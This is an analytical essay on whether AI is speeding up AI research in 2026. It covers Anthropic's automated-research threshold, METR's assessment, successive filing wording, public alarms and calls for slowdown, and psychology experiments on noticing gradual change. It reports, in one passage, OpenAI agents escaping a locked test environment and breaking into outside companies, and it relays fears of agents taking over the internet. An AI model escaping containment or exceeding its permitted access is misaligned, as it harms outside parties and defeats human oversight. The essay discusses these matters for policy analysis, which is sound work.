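The gap between them still alarmed Kwa. The computing power available for AI research was tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year, but that speedup doesn't count toward Anthropic's threshold. If, after two years, a company had eight times as much computing power and its researchers were 3.5 times as productive, its research would move about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two. A company's research could therefore become much faster without crossing the threshold.

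### The doubling test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. Anthropic updated the policy's threshold for automated AI research shortly before its August *Risk Report* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the new threshold.

One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That is close to the successor threshold. The other concerns the pace of progress, and it applies when Anthropic observes or expects all of the following:

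- Its AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continued, would probably lead to an even greater acceleration.

For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. Suppose the company's best models usually gained ten points a year on some index before AI helped much, and fifteen in the best year. A gain of twenty points would then be double the usual pace but only a third more than the best year. The second comparison keeps an unusually good year from meeting the threshold by itself.

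This test is a strict version of the speed-up threshold, because a small but measurable speedup would not meet it. It also addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement better than a count of code does, because it measures whether better AI is arriving sooner. Its weakness is that experts can disagree about which index to use, what the baseline is and what caused the change.

### What Anthropic concluded in August

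In August Anthropic concluded that it had not met the test. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not think AI had doubled its speed. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

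Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of its report with an unredacted version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unredacted version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

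METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested in its November 5 review that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a reader who sees "less than two" might well imagine 1.3 and not realize how close the company was to its own threshold.

METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but this was not its best guess. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

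### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The same day, METR published a broader assessment, based on work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

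The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The whole interval is above 1, so METR had good evidence that progress had become faster. But 2 is well inside the interval, so METR could not tell from the index whether the pace had doubled. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

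Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the combined estimate would understate Anthropic's progress.

Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With Anthropic's unreleased models added, the scores look more like a steady acceleration. The published estimates also rose gradually during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a similar document for a Haiku model, and then to METR's 1.9.

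This partly supports the small-steps explanation. No estimate was far enough above the previous one to be news, and the uncertainty in each was larger than the gap between them, so even an attentive reader could not have named the week in which the pace doubled. But outsiders also lacked the data on internal models, which showed the acceleration most clearly.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

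A faster pace is evidence of self-improvement only if AI caused it. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, but that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds about 0.7, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. On these numbers, AI made progress roughly 60% faster than it would otherwise have been. AI alone would not have doubled the pace, but under Anthropic's policy it only has to be a substantial part of the cause.

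Readers can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. The company said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it all.

If the redacted evidence would help competitors build better AI sooner, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. But without it, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question. That judgment can't replace the data, but it deserves a fair amount of trust because METR has a good record of publishing results that cut against expectations, such as its 2025 finding that AI slowed programmers down.

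Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence. She then worked out what a doubled pace would imply about Anthropic's researchers:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the old progress, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times.
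2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, and only the researchers speed up, research moves at the square root of their speedup. To make it two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help from AI. Cotra guessed that the speedup needed by November was around ten times.

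A tenfold speedup in this sense is as if every researcher could think, read and talk ten times as fast, fitting ten working days into each day that passed outside. Cotra noted that the tenfold figure matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speedup from internal models at about twelve times. But similar reports have been badly wrong before, so the match is weak evidence.

Kwa's figure of 2.5 is much lower, and the two are hard to reconcile completely. Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents alone in the second quarter, while Cotra estimated the effect of all AI help several months later, with better models. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers had become ten times as fast could reason in the opposite direction from Cotra and conclude that AI probably hadn't doubled the pace, and that either the benchmarks overstate the acceleration or other causes account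 for more of it.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Its conclusions surprised many people, including some at METR, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. AP (2026) reported the main finding the day it came out, under a headline that also mentioned calls for a slowdown.

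### Three versions of the stock-market filing

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that does this in the United States has to describe the risks to its business in a filing with regulators. The first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26. Anthropic amended it twice in the next fifteen days, and Zinner compares how the wording on acceleration changed:

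- **October 26.** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.
- **November 2.** The company added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it happened. In this version it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
- **November 10.** Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

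Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated the day before the last amendment. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Under the policy, the company crosses the threshold if it expects a doubling. Someone who looked only at the newest model would conclude that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, although it had, according to the amended filing.

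Anthropic disclosed its decision that it had met a major safety threshold by changing a paragraph in the third version of a long financial filing, which was a poor way to raise an alarm. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

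Investors also had a reason to read the paragraph as good news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Someone buying shares on that basis would see faster AI research as a sign that the plan is working.

### Lagging indicators

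Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which are measures that show a change only after the work that caused it is done. Benchmark scores lag because researchers first have to find an improvement, train a model that uses it, and test the result. One high score could also be luck, so it takes several models to show that the pace has changed.

Suppose a company's models gain one point a month on some index, and on January 1 its research becomes twice as fast. If research takes three months to show up in a tested model, the scores stay on the old trend until April, then rise by two points a month instead of one. If individual models often land three points above or below the trend, the company can't be confident of a change until about August, when the scores are four points above the old trend. By then it has done as much research in seven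 months as it would previously have done in fourteen.

This helps explain why Anthropic recognized an earlier acceleration only afterward. It was probably the one that began in late 2025, since METR's baseline period ends then and Anthropic's August report discussed a speedup from that year. METR did not publish its estimate of the faster pace until November 2026.

The delay would have existed even if progress had jumped in a single day, so it explains part of the lack of alarm regardless of how small the steps were. Small steps lengthen the delay, though, because a slight change of pace takes longer to distinguish from noise than a large one.

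Some measures are available sooner, but they are only weak evidence of whether research is faster. Code per engineer had already risen to 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, and a company can survey its staff or examine an unreleased model at any time. But extra code may be worthless, and people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable. A company that acts on this early evidence will sometimes be wrong, though waiting for strong evidence means acting late.

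Anthropic's policy deals with this by letting the company act on what it expects. That makes sense for a threshold meant to prompt precautions, since precautions are most useful before the acceleration arrives. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some material, including "forecasts of metrics for future models."

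Anthropic's policy calls for "eyes on everything" once the company meets the threshold. The company plans to record its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by people and AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and it will publish risk reports for outsiders to review. In the filing, Anthropic warned that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", and that the work may become difficult for any person or group to understand and control.

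Better records could help with that problem, but they don't slow anything down. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the AI industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them alone. On November 10, the threshold had been met and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

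## July to December 2026: what people did raise the alarm about

People had been raising alarms about AI for months before Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Most cited AI that builds AI as a reason, but few mentioned the share of code that AI was writing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stated trigger | Self-improvement among the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
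| July 28 | AI company employees publish an open letter | AI companies may be close to automating AI research | Yes, the main one |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Labs are racing to build superintelligence | Yes |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | AI is speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies | Yes |
| September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduce a bill | The danger of superintelligent AI | Casar later proposed a separate ban on it |
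| November 30 | Amodei outlines a law | AI progress keeps getting faster | Yes, with a proposed speed limit |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits for all labs | AI may come to exceed human ability by too much | The limits are on ability |

### The disclosures before the letter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the calls for a slowdown to three disclosures by AI companies. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company published the share of its code that Claude wrote and became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including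 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Only the June report was about AI writing code, and it had to compete for attention with other news about Anthropic. The Commerce Department had just ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and the press was covering the dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations called the report "arguably the most important development" of the period.

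Others suspected a sales pitch. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days before it called for a pause mechanism. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He offered this as an example of how fast AI was improving, not as a cause for alarm, and added that AI had made similar gains in biology, physics and math.

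The OpenAI incident caused more alarm. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but unlike the gradual rise in the percentage of code written by AI, it happened on a specific date and had victims. It did not directly involve AI writing the software behind AI.

### The employees' letter

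A week later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that kind of progress. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By September 19 it had 1,386 signatures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had by then added a comment supporting the idea but warning that doing it badly could make things worse.

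The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they were not yet asking for one. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future". So the trigger was a level of automation that the signatories expected soon but did not believe AI had already reached.

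They went to the government because of the prisoner's dilemma. Two labs may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by carrying on at full speed, because it gets ahead if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't. So neither slows. Persuading each lab separately that AI is dangerous doesn't solve this, since each may already believe it. The labs need a way to commit together and to check that the other is keeping its word.

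John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came close to describing the letter as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. He signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A possible need for coordination is weaker than a reason to act immediately, but no model release had made even that common knowledge.

Some signatories were also surprised by changes they had watched up close. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, said she was surprised every few months, however often she revised her predictions. If small steps dull people's reactions, these two should have been among the calmest, because following AI was their job. But employees who felt calm had little reason to sign, so we can't tell from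 the signatories' comments how common such surprise was.

The next month OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra. Its stated reason was cybersecurity.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he worked on training models. He had earlier worked at OpenAI. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he left because he was concerned about recursive self-improvement.

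His post had over 110 million views a day later and over 150 million the day after that. Yet his argument was familiar, and Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning spread when so many others hadn't.

Part of the answer is probably that a senior colleague agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He is much harder to dismiss as uninformed than an outsider would be, because his job is to solve the problem.

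Coxon also gave up equity by leaving two months before it would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. This made him more credible than the company had been in June, when skeptics could point to its plans to sell shares. But Hubinger still worked there, and some people took his post for marketing.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not used the post to answer the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do about it.

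### Amodei's call and the nine hours that followed

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons.

His first reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. People were still involved, so this was only partial recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the OpenAI incident. He thought agents with the same faults but more ability could do catastrophic damage, and feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

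Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were capable enough to go wrong in ways researchers could learn from, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this argument, the right time to slow down depends on what models can do, even if nobody can say exactly when they became able to do it.

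The resignation can't fully explain Amodei's essay. He had signed the employees' letter in July, and he wrote that he had changed his mind over several months. But the resignation gave him a much larger audience. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the safety debate reached the public that week, and credited Coxon.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This came closest to an alarm moment in 2026, because the heads of rival companies agreed that a response was due and each could see that the others agreed.

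They were less clear about what the response would be. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banks in some countries already have government supervisors working inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
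3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access. The others depended on governments.

A few days later Anthropic published another measure of AI's share of its work. Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an AP story, described uncertainty about self-improvement as central to people's fears. It also quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who offered what he considered a more grounded view. He said people had been using each generation of models to write code for the next "for years", and that AI's attempts to improve AI had brought minor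 gains rather than big creative leaps.

Thickstun was right about the history, but a process that has gone on for years can still speed up.

### The case against the alarm

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, considered the fears overblown, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

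The prisoner's dilemma explains why a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but not why it can't slow down, and a company that believed its own warnings might accept some disadvantage. Amodei's answer was partly that some of the agreements he wanted between competitors would be hard to make lawfully without government support.

In December Axios reported that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had made a similar accusation in September, saying that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that an unrestrained race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He didn't think the industry should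 regulate itself.

These critics had reason to question who should write the rules. A company with plenty of money and staff can afford tests that a small competitor can't, and a limit on everyone's pace may protect whoever is ahead. But Amodei could benefit from his solution and still be right about the danger, and none of these objections shows that AI wasn't speeding up AI research.

Politicians were slow to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the companies' warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington. Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it. By late October, Washington had begun to see AI leaders as a political liability, according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

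Sanders and Casar went further than the companies had. In September they introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason, which objected that it would criminalize systems already in use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would need to define the term clearly. As the AP story noted, some companies use it for any help AI gives in improving models, which would cover much of their ordinary work, and others only for AI that improves models without people.

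### Two proposals on one day

Amodei published more detailed proposals on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) covers five principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He again rejected a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

A speed limit requires a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own.

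To see what a wait can do, take the earlier example of a simple explosion, with build times of 12, 6, 3 months and so on. Suppose all work stops for a fixed time between one generation and the next:

| Wait between generations | Time for ten generations | Shortest possible gap between later ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | none |
| 14 days | 28 months | 14 days |
| 90 days | 51 months | 90 days |

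The wait hardly matters at first, when a generation takes months anyway. It matters most once AI gets very fast, because each new generation still takes at least as long as the wait. The real delay would be smaller than in the table, since people and older models would keep working during the wait.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This answers part of Sacks's question by showing that a company can slow down without permission, at least briefly. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed.

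On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal limits what models can do, whereas Amodei's speed limit applies to how soon a company can use one model to build another. Both proposals would have people set a threshold in advance, so they would not have to judge by how alarming a step felt.

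### How much attention each event got

Coxon's post is the easiest to measure. It had 150 million views, although one person can see a post several times. Shumer's essay in February had tens of millions of views.

The reaction to Anthropic's June report is harder to quantify. But if the debate reached the public in the second week of September, as Berkowitz wrote, the report had not brought it to the public three months earlier, even though it contained much better evidence about self-improvement than a resignation post could. AP covered METR's assessment in November, when the public argument about a slowdown was already two months old.

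Polls taken after the resignation show widespread concern:

- In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published around September 18, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half said slowing down would be good, and nearly three in four said technology companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm.
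- In a poll that Labow (2026) presented in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the research center AP-NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

All three came after the resignation, so they can't show how much of the concern it caused. They also don't separate fears about self-improvement from other worries about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One truck driver's main worry was self-driving trucks, so he and Coxon could both have answered "too fast" for quite different reasons.

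### A person, an incident and a level

The public reacted mostly to a person speaking out. Anthropic had warned about self-improvement in June and given figures, and the employees had warned about it again in July. Coxon's warning spread much further, though it was not based on any new measurements.

The people who run and staff the AI companies had other reasons for alarm. The July signatories were worried that AI would soon reach the level where it could automate research. By September Amodei thought AI was already speeding up its own development, and he gave equal prominence to a single event, the OpenAI incident. It's hard to know which mattered more to Amodei, but Altman's account of July suggests that the incident changed how Altman felt about risks he had known about for years.

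None of them was responding to AI writing half or more of a company's code. AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic by late 2025, and Google reached half at around the same time. Counting from the last three months of that year, the employees' letter came seven to ten months later and Coxon's resignation eight to eleven. Anthropic published its share of AI-written code on June 4. The letter followed within eight weeks, but it was about automating research and doesn't mention code.

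## Whether people miss a change that comes in small steps

AI's share of the code at AI companies rose for more than a year, and the alarms that people eventually raised were mostly about other things. Written out as an argument, the small-steps explanation goes like this:

1. People raise an alarm about AI's part in building AI only when a single step seems large to them.
2. They judge the size of a step by comparing it with how things stood just before.
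3. Compared in that way, no step between 2021 and 2026 was large.
4. So nobody raised an alarm about it, even though the steps added up to a very large change.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but two of them look doubtful. Many programmers felt a large step in late 2025, and the employees who signed the July letter were reacting to a level of automation they expected soon, regardless of the size of the last step. The remaining premise, that people compare each step only with the one before, is a claim about psychology.

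The argument resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap, but anyone who applies that rule often enough must call a single grain a heap, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, if there's no reason for alarm when AI writes 3% of a company's code, there's none at 4%, because nobody would change their mind over one percentage point. Repeating that step 77 times leads to the conclusion that there's no reason for alarm at 80% either.

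Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but hardly any conclude that a grain is a heap. Likewise, it can be right to respond differently to 3% and 80% even if there's no sharp line between them. The small-steps explanation implies that a great many people followed something like the sorites reasoning without noticing.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a closer match in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that gives them a constant electric current. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and the person can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week they may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but they may never turn it down. Taking the money looks sensible every week. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, they have $10 million and are in so much pain that they would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

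Quinn's self-torturer knows exactly how bad the higher settings are, because they can try them out at the start of each week. They go on anyway because each step brings a benefit and seems to do no harm. Programmers were in a somewhat similar position, since each new tool saved them work, and by late 2025 many of them wouldn't give up AI even for a paid trial.

Better charts should have helped if people failed to notice the change, but the charts would have added little if people noticed it and accepted each step for its benefits. For the second kind of case, Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and sticking to it, even though one more step will still look attractive then.

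### Rules for jumps and rules for levels

Suppose the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose evenly from 3% to 80% over the 15 months to May 2026, or about 5.1 percentage points a month. One observer sounds an alarm if the share rises by 20 points or more in a month. Another does so when the share first passes 50%.

| Month | AI's share of the code | Rise in the past month | 20-point jump rule | 50% level rule |
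|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | – | no alarm | no alarm |
| 5 | 29% | 5 points | no alarm | no alarm |
| 9 | 49% | 5 points | no alarm | no alarm |
| 10 | 54% | 5 points | no alarm | alarm |
| 15 | 80% | 5 points | no alarm | already sounded |

The observer with the jump rule would raise no alarm, even as the share rose to 100%. The observer with the level rule would raise one in month 10, around December 2025, about five months before the share reached 80%.

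The jump rule fails here mainly because the observer looks back only one month. If the share rises by *r* points a month and the observer compares it with the share *w* months ago, the difference is *r* × *w*. An observer who needs a difference of *J* points will therefore sound the alarm if

*w* ≥ *J* / *r*

If someone needs a rise of 20 points to notice a change (*J* = 20) and scores rise 5.1 points a month (*r* = 5.1), they have to look back about four months. Even someone who needs a rise of 50 points has to look back less than ten months. So the small-steps explanation works only if people had quite short memories of what AI used to be able to do, or needed an enormous jump to notice a change.

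Hardly anyone outside Anthropic saw monthly figures. The public got occasional announcements, and the steps between those were much larger than the monthly ones. Google's figure rose by 20 points or more twice in the year to April 2026, so an outsider who applied the 20-point rule to its announcements would have raised the alarm twice. Anthropic published the first and last figures of its rise together in June 2026, so its readers learned of nearly the whole change at once.

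The small-steps explanation should work best for people who followed every release, but many of them reported a jump, which it doesn't easily account for. By the same reasoning, the public should have been easier to alarm, because they saw the change in a few large pieces.

### Experiments on gradual change

An intact frog gets out of slowly heated water. The story that it stays until the water boils is the usual illustration of how people miss gradual change, but UC Davis calls it scientifically inaccurate. Experiments on people are more useful for finding out whether they miss such changes.

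*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested whether people miss a gradual change. Viewers watched photographs in which one object slowly appeared or disappeared over 12 seconds. In one, the chimney on a house faded away. The viewers knew that something would change and were looking for it, and afterward they clicked where they thought it had happened.

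A second group saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. A third saw one picture and guessed what might change. The researchers also ran the experiment with objects that changed color. This is how often people clicked on the right place:

| What people saw | Object appeared or disappeared | Object changed color |
|---|---|---|
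| Instant change | 97% | 92% |
| Gradual change | 64% | 31% |
| Change across a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| One picture, guessing | 16% | 20% |

Some of the correct clicks must have been lucky guesses. If viewers who missed a color change guessed as well as the guessing group did, then the share of gradual color changes that viewers really saw, *p*, satisfies *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*) = 0.31, so *p* is about 14%. The same calculation gives about 26% for color changes across a blank screen.

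The groups had only 9 to 13 people each, so the percentages are rough. But the drop from over 90% to 31% is far too large to be chance. Changes that covered more of the picture were no easier to find. When a change is slow enough, nothing draws attention to it, and people have to remember the earlier picture to notice it.

One participant in a pilot study got around this by studying the picture at the start, shutting her eyes until the end and then looking for differences. Programmers who came back to AI tools after months away did much the same thing, as did anyone who gave an old model and a new one the same test.

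The comparison with AI is weaker because the viewers had only their memory of a picture, while anyone can look up what Copilot could do in 2021. The viewers also missed the change itself, whereas people who followed AI even loosely knew it was getting better at writing code. They may have missed how much that mattered, which an experiment with fading chimneys can't test.

### The penny-jar experiment

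Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, seemed to fill the gap by testing whether people object to a change. In their first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected somebody else's estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%.

The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds, then jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty.

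From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same estimates. The paper reports that people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study, with 74 people, participants later made their own estimates of the contents. These averaged $11.14 among those who had seen the gradual rise and $10.23 among those who had seen the jump. The gradual rise had apparently shifted people's idea of what $10 in pennies looks like.

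Nobody should rely on these results now, though they would be some of the best psychological evidence for the small-steps explanation if they were sound. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, and it did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors account for the data in their joint papers, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to his entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had access to the raw data.

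Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025. A university investigation had concluded that she manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct, and those studies appeared in other papers. The failed replication alone is enough reason to set this paper aside.

Research on people's own cheating doesn't settle whether people miss gradual change in a technology. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Welsh and colleagues raised the reward for correct answers gradually for some of 73 students and abruptly for others. They concluded that small misdeeds lead to larger ones, but Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports four later experiments that cast doubt on this. In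 any case, a person who cheats a little more each time is making excuses for themselves, which is different from watching somebody else's technology improve.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

A much larger study tested how people get used to changes in the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, searched 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States for posts about the weather. They compared each county's temperature in each week of the year with the local average for that week in the 1980s. They checked whether people commented less on unusual temperatures if the preceding years had been unusual too.

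People commented more on an unusually cold week than on a normal one, but after more than five years of similar cold at that time of year, they no longer remarked on it. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that the weather of two to four years earlier counts most.

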